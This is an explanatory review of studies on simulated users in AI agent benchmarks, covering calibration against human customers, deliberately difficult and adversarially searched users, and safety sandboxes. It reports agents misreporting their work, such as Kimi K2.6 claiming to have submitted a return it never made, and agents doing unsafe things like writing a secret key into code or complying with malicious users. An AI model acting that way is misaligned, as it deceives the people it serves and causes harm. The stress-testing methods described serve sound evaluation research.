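In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent and with 31 user simulators and 451 people as customers. Each person read a task instruction, played the customer in a chat window and then filled in a survey. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulator. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

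The agent failed 36.4% of the time with people and 22.2% with the most lenient simulator. If the participants represent real customers fairly, that simulator has an evaluation bias of −14.2 percentage points and misses more than a third of the failures. It is the most extreme of the 31 simulators, so the typical bias is smaller. The failure rate with people comes from 495 conversations, so it is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way.

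Four simulators trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation produced lower agent success rates than real users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the simulators' limited ability to follow complex instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Even a good agent can fail with such a customer, so the lower rates don't show that these simulators are more realistic.

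The general-purpose simulators followed their instructions better, but they didn't write like people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. It used three words or fewer in 1.0% of its turns, compared with 29.0% for people. In one retail task, a participant answered a request for a name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished the same task in three turns.

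Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information and staying cooperative when the agent makes mistakes. They found that simulators behave differently from people and that the agent succeeds more often with most simulators than with people, but they did not establish that the differences in behaviour cause the higher success rates. Later evidence on volunteered information casts some doubt on that explanation.

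### Resembling people and matching their results

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. For each of about twenty behaviours, such as the share of polite turns, they calculate

```
match = 100 · 2 · min(simulator, people) / (simulator + people)
```

GPT-4o's politeness gives 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), a match of 48. They average the matches within four groups: communication style, how the user gives out information, clarification, and reactions to errors. The index is then

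```
index = ( style + information + clarification + reaction
          + rating agreement + 100 · (1 − calibration error) ) / 6
```

Rating agreement measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. The calibration error measures how far the agent's success rates with the simulator are from its rates with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. So only a sixth of the index concerns whether the test gives the right success rate. Here are some of the results:

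| User | User-Sim Index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 0.119 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 0.096 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.1 | 0.339 |
| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 0.140 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 60.3 | 0.081 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.192 |

Claude-3.7-Sonnet ranks 28th of 31 on the index, but its calibration error is no larger than the error between different groups of people. GPT-5.1 ranks fourth and has one of the largest calibration errors. A developer who wants to estimate a failure rate would do better to choose a simulated user by calibration error than by rank on the index. Similarly, the realism of the traffic models in *ReactSim-Bench* did not match how well they reacted.

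Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini simulate users more realistically on 50 tasks by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the simulator expressed less emotion than before. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

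This was a small experiment, and the calibration error depends a lot on which tasks are used. With the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini's error was only 0.10 on the full set. The prompt being tested didn't help in this experiment, but another might.

A later study, *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026), came closer to matching the human results, though not with every model. It reused 483 of the human conversations, in which the agent's success rate was 61%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulator and the standard prompt, the success rate differed from the human one by 21 points. PPol, the persona-writing method from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), did best on one measure of natural behaviour, but its success rate was off by 34 points. The study's own method, CUE, derives persona instructions from recorded conversations and reduced the gap to 12 points. With Llama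 3.1 8B, however, the standard prompt came closer to the human success rate than any other method, including CUE.

### Changing only the simulator

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four simulators, always with GPT-4o as the agent.

| User simulator | Agent's success rate |
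|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs. The gap of 8.9 points between the two Claude models is about three times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Seshadri and colleagues point out that Sonnet 4.5 may have done better partly because its training data included tau-bench.

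For the human comparison, they recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each completed four retail tasks. The researchers chose 18 tasks to cover a range of difficulty. They ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer, then picked three tasks from each of six levels, from no successes in five runs to five in five. To compare simulated users with people, they calculated

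```
calibration error = 100 · Σ w_i · | H_i − L_i |
```

where `H_i` is the success rate with people at difficulty level `i`, `L_i` is the rate with the simulator, and `w_i` is the share of the human conversations at that level. Zhou and colleagues adapted their measure from this one but don't multiply by 100.

With participants in the United States, the agent's overall success rate was 45.2% and the calibration error was 15.1. Its success rate with the simulator on these 18 tasks is 50% because of how the researchers picked them, so the overall rates differ by less than 5 points. This difference is much smaller than the calibration error because errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall rate but add up in the calibration error. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never with the simulator. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it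 succeeded with 39.0% of people. These two difficulty levels account for more than half of the calibration error.

### How much of the pattern is chance

Regression to the mean probably explains part of the pattern. Suppose the agent would succeed on a task in 20% of simulated conversations. It would still have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the 0% level. A second test would then give a higher success rate on average, whether the user was a person or the same simulator. Tasks at the 100% level would likewise tend to score lower on a second test. This could explain some of the underestimate on the hardest tasks, and some of the overestimate on easy tasks that Seshadri and colleagues found across countries.

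It doesn't explain the 60% level so easily. The simulator's average over all retail tasks was 67.8%, so tasks that scored 60% in five runs should on average score about the same or slightly higher in another five. They scored 39.0% with people. That suggests a real difference between people and the simulator, though only three tasks were at that level.

The politeness experiment in the same study also shows how noisy the levels are. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 of them (61%) moved to a different level. That is about what we would expect if the new prompt had made no difference, since a task with a true success rate of 50% would land on a different level in 75% of such repeats, and one with a true rate of 90% in 54%. Seshadri and colleagues instead take the changes as a sign that task difficulty is sensitive to the prompt.

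Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting tasks by difficulty with one set of simulated runs and measuring the simulator's success rate with another. Zhou and colleagues avoided most of it by defining difficulty as the average success rate across all 31 simulators.

### Customers the simulator doesn't represent

The United States participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the difference was almost 19 percentage points, although only 22 of them spoke AAVE. Among younger participants, the differences between countries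 were smaller and not statistically significant.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of dialect, because the two groups also differed by race. The two groups' messages were about equally long and equally polite. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, in 39.0% of AAVE speakers' conversations and 25.2% of the other group's. The published figures don't show why these rates differ.

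The simulator's failure rate on the 18 tasks is 50.0% whichever group it is supposed to represent. The evaluation bias is therefore very different for the two:

| Group | Failure rate with people | Bias of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.4% | +0.6 points |
| AAVE | 60.6% | −10.6 points |

A developer who saw only the simulated result would have a good estimate for one group and miss about a sixth of the failures for the other. The calibration error was also larger for AAVE speakers (20.3 compared with 11.7), but this is not separate evidence of a problem. Seshadri and colleagues compared both groups with the same simulated conversations, so if an agent does worse with one group, its results for that group will tend to be further from the simulated ones.

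They also tried giving the simulator a typical first name and a home city. The calibration error fell by 7.9 for Indian participants, hardly changed for Nigerians and rose by 8.6 for Kenyans. They re-sorted the tasks into levels after each change, so some of this movement may also be noise. The conversations showed no sign of linguistic habits particular to any country, so the name and city probably did little to reproduce the differences between real customers.

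### People playing a customer

The people in these studies pretended to be customers. They had to read a paragraph of instructions and remember what they were supposed to want. Some of these paragraphs are complicated. In one, the customer wants to split a payment between two cards. If that is impossible, they want to cancel the most expensive item. If that is impossible too, they want to switch everything to the cheapest option, and as a last resort to cancel the whole order.

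Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, and judged who was responsible.

| Responsible for the failure | With people (of 45) | With the simulator (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 11 | 22 |
| The customer alone | 28 | 18 |
| Agent and customer together | 5 | 1 |
| Something else | 1 | 4 |

Most failures with people came from the participant's own mistakes. If these shares hold for all failed conversations with participants in the United States, the agent was at least partly responsible for a failure in about 20% of all conversations with people and 26% of those with the simulator. The simulator would then overstate how often the agent is at fault, even though the agent failed less often overall with the simulator than with people. This is a rough estimate from small samples, but it shows that the direction of the bias can depend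 on which failures we count, as with at-fault collisions in driving.

As in driving, counting only the agent's own mistakes leaves out customer mistakes that a good agent could have prevented, for example by reading the order back before changing it.

A customer who really bought a keyboard is less likely to forget which switches they wanted, so the success rate with these participants may be lower than it would be with real customers. Other features of the studies raise it. The participants were supposed to finish, while a real customer can give up. Zhou and colleagues also had a GPT-5 judge discard conversations in which the participant played the role badly or filled in the survey carelessly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 15, including 6 that a researcher considered acceptable. This filter helps exclude people who weren't trying, but it probably also removed some who were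 confused. Carroll and colleagues similarly left out the Overcooked games with uncooperative players.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared simulated customers with real ones who were deciding whether to buy. The study used 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to some point and had it write the customer's next message. A second language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

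The simulated messages averaged only 0.09 higher on this scale than the real ones for customers who eventually paid, but 0.40 higher for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, and simulated ones in 13.5%. Telling the simulator that its customer could lose interest reduced the average error to a fifth of its original size, but mostly by making the eventual buyers too reluctant.

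Chen argues that a study with assigned goals can't detect this, because both the participant and the simulator are given their goals. Tau-bench doesn't measure how many customers would have left after the agent asked for their order number a third time. Sales conversations are an extreme case, though, because someone who needs to return a broken lamp has more reason to stay than someone being sold a service.

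### Customers who disagree with the score

After each conversation, participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as passes. So they reported success about equally often whether the agent had passed or failed. Some of the 33% may be correct refusals, since the survey's "no" answers included refusals because of company rules.

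A conversation can satisfy the customer and still score zero for at least three reasons. The answer key may be wrong, as it is for some of the airline tasks. The agent may have changed the wrong item without the customer noticing. Or the agent may have broken a company rule in the customer's favour, in which case the low score is right and the customer's opinion is a poor guide to compliance. Zhou and colleagues don't report how common each of these is, which anyone evaluating safety would need to know.

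The comparison between 63.6% and 77.8% is still good evidence that the choice of user changes the tau-bench score, but it is weaker evidence about how often the agent actually fails people. A task whose wrong answer key fails every conversation adds equally to both failure rates, so such tasks would make the measured gap smaller than the gap on correctly scored tasks.

### Simulator errors that leave the score looking normal

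The simulators also make plain mistakes. *τ²-Bench* (2025), from the same team as tau-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can operate a mock phone. It reports a hand check of some of its own conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the simulator. The simulator made errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. In 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively, the error was serious enough to stop the agent from solving the task. The score counts these as failures of the agent, which makes the agent look worse than it is.

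The remaining errors, which don't prevent a pass, are harder to notice. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured them in 375 tasks from four tau-bench domains. They tested seven simulators, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, a language model wrote a list of criteria based on the simulator's instructions, such as not inventing facts or giving out information before the agent asks for it. A simulator's fidelity score is the share of conversations in which it met every criterion.

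The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% when GPT-5.4-mini simulated the customer to 79.6% when Gemini-3.5-Flash did. In the retail tasks, the agent failed 41% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% with Gemini-3.5-Flash. A developer could therefore report either failure rate for the same agent just by changing the simulator.

In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulator broke its instructions. The most common error by far was volunteering information too early. One simulated telecom customer opened with a name and phone number, although the instructions said to wait until the agent asked. An agent that would not have asked can still pass this test. If the question is part of an identity check, the test therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have carried out the check.

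When the customer volunteered information, the agent's success rate was 4 points lower on average, but the effect was inconsistent, and in some cases the rate was higher. Successful conversations all received the same score, but the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions in those where the customer volunteered information.

Simulators can also behave very differently even when the agent's success rate is the same. In the telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini simulated the user, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in 47.4% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7%. In another successful conversation, a third simulator wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but never operated the phone, which stayed in airplane mode.

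If volunteering information hardly affects the success rate, it probably isn't the main reason the agent does better with simulators than with people, which weakens the "easy mode" explanation. Seshadri and colleagues' analysis of failed conversations suggests that simulators are less likely to mix up what the customer wants. Neither study settles the question, because conversations in which the simulator volunteers information may differ in other ways, and the two studies used different agents. A direct test would give people and simulators the same script for when to reveal each fact.

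The fidelity scores are uncertain because the same language model wrote the criteria and did the grading, and each simulator had only one conversation per task. Jain and Sandhu checked the telecom tasks mechanically and found 54 conversations in which the simulated customer had failed to take a required action on the phone. The grader had passed 23 of them on every criterion, so the real error rate may be higher than the scores indicate.

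Fidelity here means following the instructions, which is different from behaving like a person. The agent succeeded most often with Gemini-3.5-Flash, the simulator that followed its instructions best. People forget and misread their instructions, so making a simulator more faithful could move the agent's success rate further from its rate with real users. A faithful simulator may be a reasonable choice for a repeatable test of the agent's skills, but a developer who wants to know how often the agent will fail with customers needs a simulator that also makes the mistakes people make.

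### Whether simulated users rank agents correctly

Many developers use tau-bench to compare agents, so a bias that was the same for every agent would do little harm. The two main human studies can't show whether the bias is the same, since each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the agent, but without human users. The order of the five simulators on the User-Sim Index stayed much the same. Kantharuban and Mueller leave open whether a simulator that matches human success rates also ranks agents correctly.

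Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check that the ranking holds. This would detect a large bias but wouldn't distinguish agents of similar quality, because reliably telling a 64% success rate from a 69% one takes roughly 1,400 conversations with each agent. Zhou and colleagues collected just over a third of that number for one agent.

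## Simulated users made difficult on purpose

In the tau-bench comparison by Zhou and colleagues, simulated customers gave more information up front than real ones and pushed back less when something went wrong. Several teams have responded by building simulated users who are harder to deal with. Agents usually score lower with these users. This may be because the agents handle difficult people badly, but it may also be because the simulator withheld information the agent needed or behaved as no real customer would.

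Suppose a simulated customer wants to move a hotel booking from Friday to Saturday and pay the extra cost with a voucher. Here are three ways the conversation could go:

- **Conversation A.** The customer opens with "wrong day", gives the new date only when the agent asks, and mentions the voucher when the agent brings up payment. The agent moves the booking and says it has used the voucher, but it charges the card.
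- **Conversation B.** The customer never mentions the voucher. The agent moves the booking and charges the card.
- **Conversation C.** The customer asks to pay by voucher, then by card, then by voucher again, for no reason, until the agent gives up.

All three count as failures, but only A is clearly the agent's fault.

### Scripted uncooperative behaviour

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, took four kinds of behaviour from marketing research and chat logs:

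- **Impossible requests.** The user asks for things the agent's tools can't do, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection.
- **Digression.** The user chats about unrelated topics and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience.** The user may get angry when the agent fails or is slow. The chance rises each time, and after the first outburst the user stays cynical.
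- **Incomplete messages.** The user sends very short messages or ones cut off partway.

A tracker splits the user's goal into pieces of information and ticks each one off when the user conveys it. If a message is cut off, the tracker marks the lost part as unsent, so the user has to send it again. If the user sends a message to end the conversation early, the simulator adds the missing pieces to it. Another check keeps the user in the conversation while the agent still has something to do.

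A final goal-alignment check tests whether every piece came up somewhere in the user's messages. If one is missing, the researchers rerun the conversation until it passes. This check would reject conversation B. In a sample of 1,230 conversations, only 3% failed, and about half of those failures were the checker's mistakes, so the reruns can hardly have affected the results.

These are the success rates in 157 tau-bench tasks, with four conversations per task:

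| Agent | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Differences of 2 or 3 points could be chance. Digression did the most harm to every agent, partly because conversations were limited to 30 steps and answering small talk and complaints uses up steps. Shim and colleagues raised the limit to 50 for two agents on MultiWOZ, a set of travel-booking tasks. The gap persisted, as they conclude, but it shrank from 21 points to 13 for Qwen3-30B and from 14 to 10 for GPT-4.1-nano.

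The agents also couldn't transfer a customer to a human. Shim and colleagues had removed that option because agents relied on it so heavily. In an earlier run of 240 conversations per type of user, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 17 of the cooperative users and 87 of the impatient ones. But transferring an angry customer may be the right response for a company, so these scores leave out one safe way of coping.

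Training only on cooperative users caused a small Qwen model to have a problem similar to that of the Waymax policy trained among cars that always stop. On MultiWOZ, the model succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users but only 61.2% of those who made impossible requests. Adding difficult users to its training data raised its success rate with the latter group to 85.7%.

### Personas generated to resemble people

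*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* describes a program that writes personas, such as a distracted commuter or a privacy-conscious sceptic. Each persona is a page of instructions added to the simulator's usual prompt. The simulator holds conversations using these personas, and a classifier estimates how human its messages look, based on 19 features such as message length and politeness. A second score measures how well a set of personas covers the range of behaviour seen in real users. A language model then rewrites the program to improve both scores, and the cycle repeats up to 70 times.

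For the customer-service tasks, the human examples were the 495 conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected. In retail tasks, real users wrote 9.2 words per message, the personas 11.4 and the default simulator 54.6. Sixteen raters, who didn't know which users were real, judged real users to be human 80.0% of the time, the personas 80.4% and the default simulator 46.5%.

The safeguard for the task is much weaker than the one Shim and colleagues used. The prompt instructs the simulator to let the persona affect how it communicates but not its goal, and nothing checks that it conveyed everything. One of the evolved programs even instructs the simulator to withhold at least half of what the agent asks for and to pick something to "forget".

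In one task, the customer wants to exchange a jacket for a red one with a half zip and change their default address. One persona's instructions are to forget the address change and, if the agent asks whether there is anything else, to reply only "red half zip". A simulator that followed these instructions throughout would make the task impossible, as in conversation B.

The study reports how a Gemma 4 agent performed with four simulated users that another team wrote by hand to be sceptical, incoherent, impatient or confused. The agent succeeded in 65% of tasks in both retail and airline with the ordinary simulator, but averaged 18% in retail and 36% in airline with the difficult users. The study doesn't report how much an agent's success falls with its own personas.

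### Searching for users the agent fails with

*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) describes StressSim, a system that searches for a simulated user who makes the agent fail. A planner decides what the user will do next, and a generator puts it into words. For each task, a language model writes several sets of instructions for the planner, and the system tries each in a conversation with the agent. It keeps the sets that cause the most trouble, writes variations on them and tries again, for 20 conversations in total.

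An unrestricted search would soon find customers who never say what they want. Sharma and colleagues therefore call a conversation valid only if the customer states or explicitly confirms every necessary piece of information. The customer must also:

- sound natural
- stay consistent
- let the task progress
- avoid excessive repetition
- genuinely pursue the goal

Language models judge all of this. The search then tries to maximise

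```
score = −(share of subtasks completed) − 5 · [conversation is invalid]
```

where the bracket is 1 for an invalid conversation and 0 for a valid one. The hotel example has two subtasks, moving the booking and paying with the voucher:

| Conversation | Subtasks completed | Valid? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: terse customer, agent charges the card | 1 of 2 | Yes | −0.5 |
| B: customer never mentions the voucher | 1 of 2 | No | −5.5 |
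| C: customer keeps switching | 0 of 2 | No | −5 |

The search ranks A first, although C did more damage. A valid conversation always scores between −1 and 0 and an invalid one between −6 and −5, so no amount of failure can raise an invalid conversation above a valid one.

In the final test, the researchers replaced invalid conversations until each task had five valid ones. These are the results for 50 retail tasks from tau-bench. The last two columns estimate how often the agent would succeed in all four of four attempts at the same task.

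| Agent | Success, ordinary user | Success, StressSim | Four of four, ordinary user | Four of four, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8% | 24.0% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 27.2% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 33.2% | 29.6% | 11.2% |

Sharma and colleagues emphasise the four-of-four figure, which fell by 69% for Gemini, whereas Gemini's success rate in a single conversation fell by 35%. The four-of-four measure magnifies any decline. If an agent's success rate on every task fell from 80% to 60%, its chance of four successes in a row would fall from 41% to 13%. The single-conversation figure is closer to what one customer would experience.

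The effect was smaller elsewhere. Success in a single conversation fell by 8 to 16 points on MultiWOZ. In the airline tasks it fell by 6 points for Kimi and 9 for Gemini, and didn't fall for GPT-5.4-nano.

Sharma and colleagues also tested these agents with versions of the 2025 scripts. In the retail tasks, Gemini did about as well with angry users (60.8%) and digressing ones (62.0%) as with ordinary ones. On MultiWOZ, though, the scripted user who makes impossible requests cut its success from 94.0% to 65.2%, while StressSim cut it only to 85.6%. Almost all of those scripted conversations were valid at the first attempt. So the search doesn't reliably find the worst valid customer, and an agent that does well against it may still fail with a simpler customer.

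How difficult these users are also depends on the agent. Instructions developed against GPT-5.4-nano lowered Gemini's success to 45.6% but had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent in the table faced a customer designed for it, so the StressSim column is a poor basis for ranking the agents. Scores from self-play policies tested with their own copies have the same problem.

### Which explanations the controls exclude

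| Design | Did the user withhold something necessary? | Did the user behave as no customer would? | Compared with real users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted behaviour | Mostly excluded | Not excluded | No |
| Generated personas | Not excluded | Partly excluded, by matching human style | Yes |
| Search for failures | Mostly excluded | Partly excluded, by a language-model judge | No |

"Mostly" is needed because the checks on scripted and StressSim users test only whether the user gave each piece of information at some point, which may have been too late. In 8% of the tau-bench instructions that StressSim produced, the customer makes requests in an order that lets an early action block or alter a later one. A careful agent might ask whether there is anything else before it acts, but real customers do remember things afterwards, so it's hard to say whether the agent or the simulated user is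 to blame.

Ordinary simulators withhold or distort things too. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) generate varied replies at turning points in a conversation. They had a language model check whether messages in airline tasks matched the customer's assigned intent. The ordinary simulator's messages did not match it in 28% of cases, compared with 25% for the varied replies. In any test that compares difficult users with ordinary ones, some of the failures with ordinary users are therefore also the simulator's fault.

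To show that their scripted users behave realistically, Shim and colleagues asked nine raters to compare them with users produced by a simple prompt. The raters preferred the scripted users about 70% of the time. That shows the scripted users are better than another simulator, which may be a low standard.

Sharma and colleagues had two people check 100 conversations against the judge's rules. The published agreement figures imply the judge had passed about 51 of them. One annotator rejected five of those, and the other rejected three. If a tenth of the conversations behind Gemini's StressSim result were really invalid, and all of those failed, they would explain at most half of Gemini's 20-point fall.

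The rules also allow some strange behaviour. In a published example, a customer exchanging an office chair announces "chef's knife ready" before choosing a replacement. The agent then says it has ordered the chosen chair, but it has exchanged the old chair for an identical one.

That failure is the agent's fault, however odd the customer was. In another example, Kimi K2.6 told a customer that it had submitted a return for a kettle and a keyboard, but it had never used the tool that submits returns. Checking the agent's actions like this can establish a fault even when nobody knows how realistic the customer is. None of the three studies reports what share of the added failures are of this kind.

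### Whether harder users are more realistic

Some difficulty is clearly realistic. When restarted from purely cooperative traits (polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient), the persona search still arrived at users who caused friction, because the human conversations contained friction.

But the behaviours that make simulated users difficult are often not the most realistic ones. Real users often send very short messages, yet on tau-bench, simulated users who sent short or cut-off messages made no difference to the success rate of GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest agent that Shim and colleagues tested. On MultiWOZ, they lowered it from 92.7% to 88.2%. When the researchers gave simulated users two difficult behaviours at once, the hardest combinations for this agent on tau-bench were digression with impatience and digression with incomplete messages. Shim and colleagues also consider these two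 combinations the least natural, since people in a hurry seldom digress.

Scripting an angry outburst also makes the default simulator less like the real participants, because the simulator already used emotional language about twelve times as often as they did. The participants were only playing customers and had lost no money, so real customers are probably angrier. Two of the generated personas, an anxious commuter and an impatient executive, had the same five difficult traits switched on for the same task, but the classifier gave the commuter an 84% chance of being human and the executive 4%.

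Nor does a human-like style guarantee a realistic success rate, as Kantharuban and Mueller found when they tested the persona method.

A live study in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* provides the best evidence that harder simulated users may give more accurate results. Thirty-six people held 239 chats with two versions of the Gemma agent, one trained on conversations with the ordinary simulator and one on a mixture that included personas. The table compares the results with those from simulated tests of agents trained in the same two ways.

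| Agent's training | Ordinary simulator | Hand-written difficult users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulator only | 65.0% | 31.7% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary simulator and personas | 65.0% | 34.1% | 36.4% |

The difficult simulated users came much closer to the human results than the ordinary simulator did. This may be partly coincidence, because the tasks weren't all the same and the study encouraged people to be difficult, with on-screen cards suggesting one cooperative reply and one resistant one at each turn. The system also ended any chat in which the agent took more than 90 seconds to answer. The study presents the 7-point gap between the two agents as a 23% improvement, but that gap is only about one standard error with this many chats.

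### From failures found to failures in use

Suppose customers approach a task in ten equally common ways, and the agent fails with only one of them. The agent fails with 10% of customers, but a search that finds the failing approach will give a failure rate of 100%. If every task has one such approach, the search could give a failure rate of 100% for the whole benchmark. Averaging over more tasks doesn't help, because the search picks the worst customer it can find for each.

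Nakash and colleagues avoid this confusion by reporting failures found per 100,000 tokens. With 12 conversations per task, their method raised that number from 13.6 to 16.2. This rate measures how efficiently a tester finds failures, not how often customers will encounter them.

To estimate failure in use, a developer would need

```
failure rate in use = Σ (share of customers who behave this way)
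                        · (failure rate with such customers)
```

Tests with scripted users give rough values for the second factor. Qwen3-235B failed with 58.6% of cooperative users and 67.7% of those who digressed. If a tenth of customers digressed and the rest cooperated, its overall failure rate would be 59.5%, less than a percentage point above its rate with cooperative users alone. If half digressed, it would be 63.2%.

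None of these studies measures the first factor. Importance sampling, which converts crashes among adversarial vehicles into a crash rate, can't supply it because the method needs the natural frequency of each behaviour as an input.

Developers would have to get the frequencies from logs of real customers with their own problems to solve, including those who gave up halfway. They would need separate frequencies for each kind of task and for combinations of behaviour, since two difficult traits together did more harm than one. Rare behaviour takes a lot of data, since finding 100 examples of something 1% of customers do takes about 10,000 conversations.

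The frequencies also depend on the agent. Customers get impatient when an agent fails or is slow, so a worse agent will meet more angry customers, and figures from one company's agent may not apply to another's. The likelihood that a customer reacts in a certain way to a given reply carries over better. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) takes this approach, starting simulated users from the openings of real conversations and comparing how simulated and real users respond when the model disagrees with them.

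## Safety tests of AI agents with simulated people

Tau-bench and the tests with difficult users score whether an agent completed a task. Other tests score harm, such as a privacy leak, a payment nobody approved or help with a harmful request. Their main result is an unsafe rate, the share of runs in which the agent did something it shouldn't have. Simulated people can change this rate by asking for the harm, stopping it or failing to notice it.

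### What a sandbox contains

A sandbox is an enclosed test environment in which the agent's actions affect nothing outside. The one that Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe in *HAICOSYSTEM* has four parts:

- **The agent** gets a role and a list of tools, such as email or a patient database.
- **Imitation tools** answer its commands. When the agent sends an email, a language model writes a plausible response, but no email goes out.
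- **A simulated user** has a profile and a goal that the agent can't see.
- **A judge**, also a language model, reads the finished interaction and compares it with a checklist of safe and risky outcomes.

GPT-4o simulated the tools and the user in 132 scenarios, and also acted as judge. The 12 agents tested had an average unsafe rate of 62%. In a hand check of 100 runs, the simulated user counted as believable in 92%, but this meant only that it acted consistently with the scenario, so a user who didn't talk like a real person could still pass.

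An agent's result on a safety test can depend on how the simulated user behaves. In one published run, the user asks the agent to post some saved tweets, and the agent asks whether she wants to review them first. She tells it to post them as they are, and one turns out to be insulting. If she had asked to see them, she would probably have removed that one, and the same agent would have passed.

The user's intent can also change what counts as safe. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), an agent working for a well-meaning user passes if it completes the task with suitable precautions or pauses for confirmation. If the user is malicious, the agent passes only if it recognises this and refuses or stops before any harm occurs. If a simulated user drifts from its assigned intent, the judge would therefore apply the wrong standard.

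Tests also differ in whether they count attempted harm or only completed harm. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) measured both, using real software inside a sealed container. A script checked the final state of the files and websites, and a language model judged the agent's behaviour along the way. For an agent built on GPT-4o, the script found harm in 32.6% of the tasks in which the agent reached the risky point, while the judge, which also counted failed attempts, found unsafe behaviour in 65.8%. A count of completed harm depends more on how the simulated people behave, because they can still intervene after the agent's mistake.

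The judge can be wrong too. In a sample of the GPT-4o runs, human experts rated 71.7% unsafe and the judge only 35.9%. The judge often mistook a login error for the end of the task and missed agents that carried out a harmful request without saying they agreed to it.

### Changing what the simulated person wants

Vijayvargiya and colleagues varied the intent of the user and of other simulated people, such as coworkers who message the agent. With well-meaning users, the seven agents were unsafe in 50% to 86% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest rate, at 85.7%, but with malicious users its rate was 30%, one of the lowest, while o3-mini's was 80.7%. When the user meant well but a coworker did not, the rates ranged from 44.9% to 69.2%.

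So a test with only malicious users would have made Claude Sonnet 3.7 look like one of the safer agents. But the tasks also changed with the user's intent, so the 56-point gap isn't due to the user alone. The tasks with well-meaning users contained hazards that were easy to overlook. In one, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key into a program's code while carrying out a harmless request.

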